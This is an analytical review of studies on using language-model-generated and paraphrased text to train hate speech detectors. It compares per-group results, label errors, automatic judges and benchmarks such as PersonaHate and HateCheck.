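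Swapping one group's name for another in existing examples is a poor way to supply missing stereotypes. A demand that [group] learn the language makes sense about immigrants but not about women, and a complaint about reserved parking spaces makes sense about disabled people but not about Muslims. Swapping within a category can fail too, because people attack each religion in different ways, as Casula and Tonelli (2025) note in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*. Swapping can also spoil harmless examples. "Deaf people can't hear the fire alarm" is a sensible warning, but replacing "Deaf people" with "Muslims" makes it false and faintly insulting while leaving it labelled "harmless".

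Swapped text probably helps most with insults that could target anyone, much like the extra training on HateCheck sentences that Luz de Araujo and Roth tested.

### An experiment with seven targets

Camilla Casula and Sara Tonelli measured the effect of augmentation on each target in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*. To imitate a small project, they drew 1,000 posts at random from Measuring Hate Speech and aimed to add 30,000 examples, half of them hateful. They generated the texts with four small open language models (OPT, T5 and a version of each trained to follow instructions). They either trained a model further on the 1,000 posts or showed it three posts at a time. They also named a target in half the 16 setups, requesting equal numbers of texts about each of the seven targets. A filter trained on the same 1,000 posts then removed texts that did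 not seem to match their label.

The main alternative to generating posts was to edit existing ones by replacing words with synonyms, inserting words, changing their order or deleting them at random. These edits do not deliberately swap group names. Another comparison repeated the original posts until there were 31,000. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each version of the data and tested it on other human-written posts from the same corpus. The table gives F1 for hateful posts, averaged over five samples. The T5 columns use the version that Casula and Tonelli trained further and asked for posts about named targets.

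| Target | Original posts only | Posts repeated | Word edits added | T5 text added | Half edits, half T5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| Race | 69.6 | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Origin | 49.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| Sexuality | 75.6 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Religion | 48.5 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| Disability | 69.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 80.8 |
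| Age | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Group gap | 27.1 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 |

Word edits did better than all 16 generator setups for every target except age. Mixing edits with T5 text did better still, with significant gains over edits alone for gender, sexuality and religion. Its lead is probably slightly overstated, because it was the best of 16 mixtures. Generation also took a lot of computing, about 500 hours for eight million texts.

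The 2025 version of the study added Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and newer model, and reached the same conclusion. Llama beat the word edits on age, with a score of 62.0, and came within three points of them on every other target. All these generators are small by today's standards, and a stronger model might beat the edits.

### Where the gains came from

Repeating posts adds no information, but it raised the score for religion by 8.6 points, compared with 14.3 for the best mixture. For origin, repetition gained 7.1 points and the mixture 9.9. Repetition probably helped because it made training longer. The detector without augmentation processed 5,000 examples (five passes over 1,000 posts), while the augmented ones processed up to 93,000. Repetition is therefore the fairer baseline. The mixture beat it by 7.6 points for disability, 5.7 for religion and between 2.8 and 4.3 for the other targets.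 Disability is rare in the corpus, so this is some evidence that new text can help a neglected group.

However, more even coverage doesn't explain the gain. The word edits produced about 30 versions of each original post, so each target's share of the data stayed roughly the same, but the score for disability rose by 10.1 points. Repetition alone narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served targets by about four points, and none of the other methods in the table narrowed it much further.

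The quality of the generated texts gives another reason for doubt. Two annotators read 70 filtered texts from each setup. Everything they read from one T5 setup was nonsense, but the detector trained on it had an overall F1 of 70.0 for hateful posts, and no other generator in the original study led to a higher score. Llama's most convincing set of texts was 89% realistic and 98% correctly labelled, but it raised F1 only from 65.2 to 66.8. Casula and Tonelli don't explain this mismatch. A detector can't learn a stereotype about disabled people from nonsense, so the benefit must come from something else, such as longer training or less reliance on single words.

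When the prompt named a target group, only 36% to 72% of the generated texts concerned that group, excluding the T5 setup that produced only nonsense. One request for a hateful post about age produced an insult to white men. The 2025 results allow 12 comparisons of the same generator with and without a named target, but two setups have identical scores for all seven targets, which looks like a copying error. Excluding those two comparisons, naming the target raised the score more often for disability (eight of ten cases) than for religion (five) or age (four).

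The methods ranked differently on HateCheck. The T5 mixture, the best on ordinary posts, scored lower than word edits alone for all seven HateCheck groups, while a mixture of edits and text from OPT scored higher than edits alone for all seven. For disabled people, F1 was 11.3 without augmentation, 32.3 with the T5 mixture, 46.3 with word edits and 53.3 with the OPT mixture. These gains are large, but even the highest score is well below what a program would have scored by flagging every sentence, which is above 80.

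The score for disability was 69.8 on ordinary posts but 11.3 on HateCheck, which also suggests that the first score is a poor measure of how well disabled people are protected. Many of the corpus's hateful posts about disability contain variants of one slur, so a detector can score well by learning that slur and still miss a hateful sentence that names disabled people in ordinary words.

### What people found in rewritten posts

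Paraphrasing real posts seems safer than inventing new ones, because each paraphrase starts from something a person wrote. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had three language models paraphrase the Measuring Hate Speech training posts. Two experts then read 3,000 of the paraphrases, half of them based on hateful posts.

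Almost half of the paraphrases no longer matched the original label, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. One rude demand to stop some queer feminist talk became a request to "kindly halt this conduct". Some harmless posts became hateful. One sarcastic post mocked the idea that brown people defending their homes are barbaric, but the paraphrase dropped the sarcasm and called them savage. That paraphrase would still have been labelled harmless in training.

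More than a third of the paraphrases no longer mentioned the group in the original. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell more than those of religion and disability. Over half of the posts about several identities mentioned only one or none after paraphrasing, so paraphrasing makes examples of attacks on, say, Black women even scarcer.

Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from writing hate against the most common targets. Vocabulary may be another reason. In the original hateful posts about gender, race and sexuality, the most typical words include many slurs, while typical posts about religion more often use ordinary names such as "Muslims". A model that removes slurs will therefore remove more mentions of targets in the first three categories than of religious groups.

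No slur remained among the ten most typical words of the hateful paraphrases for any target. Words such as "individuals", "woman", "homosexual" and, for disability, "intellectually" and "impaired" took their place. Training on these texts could therefore strengthen the identity-term shortcut. Paraphrasing may also turn a general insult built on a disability slur into a statement about impairment, so that it looks like an example about disabled people.

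The experts did not record whether the paraphrases kept dialect. They judged only 1% or 2% of them ungrammatical, but their instructions counted dialect as correct grammar, so this figure doesn't show whether it was kept. The formal vocabulary makes it likely that some dialect was lost. In a separate set of 500 texts, three quarters of them paraphrases, the experts told human from machine writing 88% of the time, compared with 75% for always guessing "machine".

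These distorted texts still improved detection on unfamiliar data. The table gives macro F1 for a large version of RoBERTa trained with and without paraphrases by Mixtral, one of the three models.

| Training data | Measuring Hate Speech | Tweets labelled for offensiveness | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,132 human-written posts | 81.1 | 50.7 | 38.6 |
| The same posts plus all usable paraphrases | 81.1 | 59.3 | 61.9 |
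| The same posts plus paraphrases that passed a classifier | 81.3 | 52.7 | 45.5 |

The wrong labels may have contributed to the improvement. If a detector learns that polite remarks about a group are hateful, it flags more text, which helps on a test like HateCheck, where most cases are hateful. But flagging every case would give a macro F1 of only about 41, so the detector must also have become better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones.

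### Gains for a group and gains on average

The seven-target experiment reports results for neglected groups, and so does the study by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that machine-written data improved results for weakly detected groups, and they concluded that covering many groups mattered. Most other augmentation studies report only averages.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) reports large improvements in F1 for hateful text across several detectors and datasets. Some detectors' scores were still rising beyond 240,000 generated texts. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the gains. However, the generators were trained on existing datasets, with one generator for each label, and the method doesn't correct imbalances between groups. The new texts contained many hateful words missing from the original data, which would help detect explicit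 hate more than insinuation.

Casula and Tonelli were more sceptical in their 2023 study. Starting from 500 or 2,000 examples from each of four datasets, they found that generated text did not reliably help and had unpredictable effects on the words that detectors associate with offence. The paraphrase experiment also gives scores for whole datasets, so its large gain on HateCheck could be concentrated in a few groups.

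*ToxiGAN* (2026) compares a newer generation method with older ones on four datasets, using macro F1 over all classes and F1 for hateful text. Macro F1 weights rare and common classes equally, but the classes in two of the datasets are broad. One dataset covers racism and sexism, and the other covers gender, race and religion. Neither has a separate class for disability or age, so even per-class scores could not show better detection of hate speech against disabled or older people.

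### Languages with little data

*Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) compares several ways to augment data in languages with few labelled posts. It tests detectors on text from the same domain as the training data and from other domains, and finds "no single recipe". It also stresses the role of people who know the local context, both in creating the data and checking how detectors perform as topics change.

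Neglected groups in these languages are the hardest to cover. In eight of the African languages that Muhammad and colleagues studied, a developer would have no hateful posts about disabled people to edit or paraphrase. Translating English examples would import English stereotypes, and English data contain little about castes or local ethnic groups. Language models also tend to write less reliably in such languages, so local reviewers are more necessary, but they may also be hardest to find there.

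### Refusals, stereotypes and attempts to correct them

The main objection to augmentation with language models is that what the detector learns about each group depends on what the model generates. A model may refuse to attack one group, insult another only mildly and repeat only the best-known stereotypes about a third. In the paraphrase study, 14% of Llama 2's outputs, 11% of Mistral's and 5% of Mixtral's were refusals or descriptions of the post. The study counts these failures by model, not by group, so it doesn't show which groups are most affected. GPT-3's recall of coded terms suggests that less-discussed groups are likely to be, since it recalled far more racist terms than transphobic ones. If models have learned least about the groups with the least written about them, augmentation will produce its weakest examples for the groups that most need more data.

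Filtering removes many mislabelled texts, but the filter learns from the same sparse data as the detector. Suppose it recognises 90% of hate against group A and 40% of hate against group B, and a model generates 1,000 hateful texts about each group. The filter keeps 900 texts about A and 400 about B, and the detector would have learned something new from the 600 discarded texts about B. In the paraphrase study, filtering reduced the hateful share of the new texts from 26% to between 2% and 4% and removed most of the gain on HateCheck.

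Human reviewers can catch a wrong label, a missing group or an implausible stereotype that a filter would miss. At 20 seconds per text, one person would need about 167 hours to read 30,000 texts. Reading a sample of the texts for each group takes less time and would still show if, for example, half of the texts requested about age were about something else. Members of the targeted group are probably the best reviewers, because outsiders often misjudge what harms the group.

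Seeding the model with real examples helps keep its text close to what people write. Casula and Tonelli found that naming the target, which also meant showing the model posts about that target, usually made the texts more realistic and their labels more accurate. Even so, many paraphrases in the later study lost their hostility or their target, although every one began as a real post. Seeding also can't add much variety when real examples are scarce. Given four hateful posts about older people, a model can write 1,000 variations on the same four ideas, and a detector trained on them may still miss a fifth idea.

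## Training sets made wholly of generated text

A developer can also have language models write every training example. The number of examples about a rare group then doesn't depend on how many real posts someone has found, but the detector learns only what the models write about that group. Zhang and colleagues took this approach for PersonaHate, a collection nearly three times the size of ToxiGen. Their paper is a preprint, and no independent team seems to have retested the training set yet.

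### 2,285 speakers and 34 groups

To vary the texts, Zhang and colleagues had the models write in the voices of many different speakers, using short descriptions from two sources. GPT-4o read hostile posts from 2016 to 2019 on the politics board of the forum 4chan and described the kind of person who would write each one. Removing near-duplicates left 257,473 descriptions. The researchers took another 200,000 from PersonaHub, a public collection of general-purpose descriptions. A program then repeatedly picked the description least similar to those it had already chosen, until it had 1,285 from 4chan and 1,000 from PersonaHub. A random sample would have contained mostly common types, such as political commentators.

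Eight language models wrote about each of 34 groups in the voice of each speaker, once with positive views and once with negative views. Removing refusals and fragments left 791,283 texts. GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash together wrote a fifth of all the texts but, by the published rates, only about 5% of the hateful ones. Five small open models wrote the rest, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote about a quarter of the hateful texts.

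Six automatic judges labelled every text. Four were language models that had also generated some of the texts, and the other two were OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3. A text counts as hateful if at least four judges labelled it hate speech, and 109,788 texts (13.9%) meet this threshold. The share ranges from 27.0% for texts about Jews to 3.5% for texts about atheists.

The training set contains up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts about each group. Only atheists (872 hateful texts) and straight people (854) fell short, so the 67,452 texts are almost perfectly even across groups.

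The dataset's harmless half may be more useful than the encyclopedia passages that Dixon and colleagues added to their data. The models received 621,520 requests for positive views, so at least 170,000 of the usable texts must express negative views, and at least 60,000 of those count as harmless. If the judges were right, these 60,000 texts are criticism without hate, the kind of harmless text that Wiegand and colleagues recommend.

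### How reliable the labels are

Three people labelled each of 400 texts, and their majority label matched the automatic one on 87.0%. On the 281 texts where all three people agreed, the automatic label matched theirs in 276 cases (98.2%). On the other 119, where they disagreed, it matched the majority in about 72 cases (61%), which is not much better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 400 texts to cover every level of agreement among the judges, so the 87.0% is not an estimate for the whole collection. The published scores imply that about 60% of the sample was hateful. The sample also has only about 12 texts per group, too few to show whether the labels are worse for some groups than for others.

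Texts that two or three judges considered hateful are labelled harmless. There are 3,771 such texts about non-binary people, nearly three times as many as the 1,338 labelled hateful. If the researchers drew the harmless examples at random, such texts made up about 16% of those about non-binary people, compared with 7% for straight people. A detector could therefore learn to be more lenient about hostility to non-binary people than to straight people, even though both groups have similar numbers of examples.

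People judged 59.0% of the generated texts to be human-written, compared with 77.5% of real posts from HateXplain. Most of the generated texts therefore sound plausible, but they can still contain stereotypes that nobody uses or omit common ones.

### Results on generated and human-written tests

Zhang and colleagues began by training detectors that had not previously learned from labelled hate speech. The best, built on DeBERTa, reached an average F1 of 77.5 on four test sets. Cardiff-RoBERTa, an existing detector trained on 13 human-labelled datasets, reached 78.5. The DeBERTa detector processes 520 texts a second on one graphics processor, which makes it practical for a website that can't afford to send every post to a large language model.

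They then trained existing models further on PersonaHate. One of the four test sets, HateBenchSet, consists of generated text, and the other three consist of human-written posts. The table gives F1 before and after the extra training, with the average change on the three human-written sets in the last column.

| Model | HateBenchSet (generated) | HateXplain | Davidson's tweets | Measuring Hate Speech | Change on human-written text |
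|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTW-RoBERTa, trained on DynaHate | 79.4 → 87.8 | 72.4 → 69.2 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 66.7 → 70.8 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 71.7 → 74.1 | 90.8 → 84.6 | 68.8 → 70.1 | −0.8 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 63.5 → 65.0 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 70.8 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 63.7 → 65.7 | 71.9 → 74.6 | 71.8 → 69.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 69.3 → 77.1 | 74.4 → 82.6 | 60.8 → 68.0 | +7.7 |

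After the extra training, all four existing detectors improved by 4 to 11 points on generated text but hardly changed on human-written text. LFTW-RoBERTa's average F1 over all four sets rose from 75.2 to 77.3, but the whole gain came from HateBenchSet, and its F1 on HateXplain fell by about three points.

Llama-3.1-8B gained on every set, and its average rose from 70.7 to 78.4. It started without any training for this task, so part of the gain may come from learning how readily to answer "yes". This effect can be large. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the four language models that Zhang and colleagues trained to answer "yes" or "no", raised its average F1 from 9.1 to 67.4, but its low starting score means that it had been answering "no" to nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues do not report training the same Llama model on an equal number of human-written posts, which would be necessary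 to measure what generated text adds.

### The 12 weakest groups

The paper's most direct evidence about neglected groups comes from an experiment with Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Zhang and colleagues picked 12 groups for which the model did badly on HateBenchSet before they trained it. For each group, they trained a separate copy of the model on about 2,000 texts about that group. They also trained one copy on the full set.

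| Group | F1, untrained | F1, trained on this group (about 2,000 texts) | F1, trained on all 34 groups (about 67,000 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically disabled people | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
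| Average of all 12 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

The researchers conclude that examples about other groups help even the weakest ones. But the full set is also more than 30 times as large, and the model may just need more than 2,000 texts to learn the task. Flagging every text in HateBenchSet would give an F1 of about 63, so most of the copies trained on one group had not learned to classify well.

The benefit of the larger set also varied by group. It added 49 points for Christians but fewer than five for Asian people. Training on 2,000 texts about Asian people had already produced most of the improvement for that group. A fairer test would train one copy of the model on 2,000 texts about a single group and another on 2,000 texts spread across all 34 groups, then compare their results on that single group.

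### More groups or more writers

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison with equal numbers of texts, using DeBERTa, but report only averages over the four test sets. The paper's results table and text also give different figures for the same experiments.

| What changed | Average F1, results table | Average F1, running text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 34 groups (2,000 texts, eight generators) | 70.8 → 72.6 | 68.9 → 69.3 |
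| 5 → 34 groups (10,000 texts, one generator) | 72.4 → 74.7 | 69.1 → 75.8 |
| 1 → 8 generators (2,000 texts, one group) | 64.5 → 70.8 | 67.6 → 68.9 |
| 1 → 8 generators (10,000 texts, five groups) | 72.4 → 76.4 | 69.1 → 76.1 |

According to the results table, covering more groups added about two points, while using more generators added four to six. A separate table of significance tests lists a 10.2-point gain for group coverage, but this equals the difference between the scores for 2,000 texts about one group (64.5) and 10,000 texts about 34 groups (74.7), so it combines the effects of coverage and size. The other figures in the significance table fit the results table, which makes the results table more credible than the running text.

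Even the two-point gain varied by dataset. With more groups, F1 rose by about five points on Davidson's tweets and three on Measuring Hate Speech. On HateXplain, it fell by 1.8 points in the smaller experiment and did not change in the larger one.

Another experiment increased the number of groups and texts together. Average F1 was 74.3 with 10 groups and 20,000 texts, 75.6 with 17 groups and 34,000 texts, and 77.6 with the full set. Yet the detector trained on five groups and 10,000 texts had scored 76.4, higher than the first two. The choice of groups may therefore matter as much as their number. None of these experiments gives scores by group, so they can't show whether wider coverage helps the groups on which detectors perform worst.

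### Examples for new targets

Generated text has an advantage when hostility turns to a new target, because it takes hours to produce, while human-labelled data takes months. *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces hateful hashtags on Twitter from 2019 to 2022. Hostility to older people over Covid-19 peaked between March and April 2020, before anyone could have collected and labelled a large dataset. According to the paper, retraining Perspective requires at least 20,000 examples of a label.

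The same researchers built the New-Wave Hate benchmark of 4,000 tweets, 1,647 of them hateful. Crowdworkers labelled the tweets and two experts corrected the labels. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark to test a much smaller update. They generated 540 examples about the benchmark's six topics, half hateful and half harmless, and trained three detectors on them.

| Detector | All topics | Ageism | Masks | Anti-Asian hate |
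|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 63.2 → 69.9 | 40.0 → 54.4 | 57.1 → 70.2 | 75.0 → 76.7 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 61.1 → 72.7 | 42.5 → 61.5 | 40.7 → 67.9 | 76.7 → 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 76.7 | 49.8 → 68.5 | 58.4 → 70.4 | 67.0 → 83.8 |

Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of about 58, so the detectors improved from barely useful to moderately good. Because the tweets are human-written, this improvement is stronger evidence than the gains on HateBenchSet.

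The two RoBERTa detectors improved far more on ageism and masks than on anti-Asian hate. Many definitions of hate speech omit age and opinions about masks, so the 540 examples may mainly have taught the detectors to count hostility on these topics as hate speech. Training control detectors on 540 examples about the usual 34 groups would help separate this effect from that of extra training in general.

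Vishwamitra and colleagues propose a method that needs no retraining. Their system extracts new targets and insults from a few early posts and adds them to the instructions of a language model, which then answers a series of questions about each post. Comparing this method with training on generated examples would show whether the examples add anything beyond a list of new targets and insults.

The generators date from 2024 and 2025, so their own training data probably also included years of discussion of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. In the first week of a new event, a model would have to generate insults without such data, and they might differ from the ones people use.

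### Judges and tests with the same weaknesses

Automatic labels can pass the judges' weaknesses on to the new detector. Llama Guard 3, one of the six judges, missed a far larger share of hate based on sexuality than of hate based on religion. Voting removes mistakes that a single judge makes, but it can widen a gap that most judges share. Suppose each judge recognises 90% of hate against group A and 60% of hate against group B, and their mistakes are independent. Then 98% of the hate against A will get at least four of the six votes, compared with 54% of the hate against B, so the gap grows from 30 points to 44.

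Balancing the training set afterwards hides this problem. Group B still gets its 1,000 hateful examples, but only of a kind that the judges recognise. The hateful texts they missed go into the harmless pool, where they can train the detector to classify subtle hostility to B as harmless.

The choice of speakers has a similar bias. The 4chan descriptions come only from long posts with high Perspective scores for identity attacks. Perspective often misses implicit hate, so the speakers probably include few people who express hate by insinuation.

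Some evidence is more reassuring. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, OpenAI's service, another of the six judges, seemed the least biased of the services they audited. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes work by Horych (2025) in which classifiers trained on the combined labels of several language models outperformed the individual models on several measures. The review also warns that such data can amplify the models' existing biases. Averaging the labels cancels errors that differ between models, but not errors they make about the same group in the same direction.

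A test can favour a detector from the same developer as the model that labelled the test data. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* used GPT-5-mini to label a new version of HateBenchSet, and OpenAI's newer moderation model ranked first on it. On the original texts, which had human labels, another detector did better than OpenAI's. The researchers suspect the ranking changed because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini.

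Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because all four of their test sets have human labels. They also used one of the sets, HateXplain, to choose the four-vote rule, but choosing among four thresholds can't have inflated the scores much.

The group-level results are less certain because they rest on HateBenchSet alone. HateBenchSet and PersonaHate both consist of generated text about the same 34 groups, with about the same average length. The two papers also share two authors. Different models generated the two sets, so the detector can't have learned the exact patterns of the models used for the test, but language models may write more like one another than like people. HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech both record the target of each post, so scores by group on those sets would show whether the gains for disabled people or immigrants extend to what people write about them.

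### Other generated sets

Generated hate may also be too uniform. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on generated toxic text did up to 30% worse than those trained on human-written text, which the researchers attribute to the small, repetitive vocabulary of insults in the generated text. Rewriting is a different task from detection, but a detector trained on only a few insults would have a similar problem.

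Zhang and colleagues present PersonaHate as more varied, but they compare its vocabulary with that of HateBenchSet, not with that of human-written posts. The size of the advantage is also unclear, because PersonaHate has 85% more distinct words than HateBenchSet in samples of 5,000 texts but only 22% more in samples of 7,838. Their other measure, the average distance in meaning between texts, can be high even for nonsense. Within HateBenchSet, it is highest for OPT, an old model whose output includes incomplete text and stray fragments.

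*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) turns openly hateful, human-written posts into arguments that sound reasonable and leave the reader to draw the hostile conclusion, such as a general remark about crime followed by a claim that [group] cause it. The set has 4,745 texts about 28 groups and is meant for testing detectors, not training them. Classifiers, general language models and safety models all did worse on these arguments than on the open hate. Some of that drop is by design, because the method keeps only texts that pass a safety filter.

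SoftHateBench inherits gaps in group coverage from older data. Su and colleagues drew their starting posts from six existing collections, including HateXplain and Davidson's tweets, and dropped any group with fewer than 20 posts. PersonaHate avoids this limit because developers can add groups by name, although its current 34 groups come from earlier benchmarks.

Newer generators may not make such sets easier to build. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated the original requests with nine models. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253. Developers who rely on generated hate speech may therefore have to keep using small or old models, whose knowledge of recent slang and rarely discussed groups is probably weakest.
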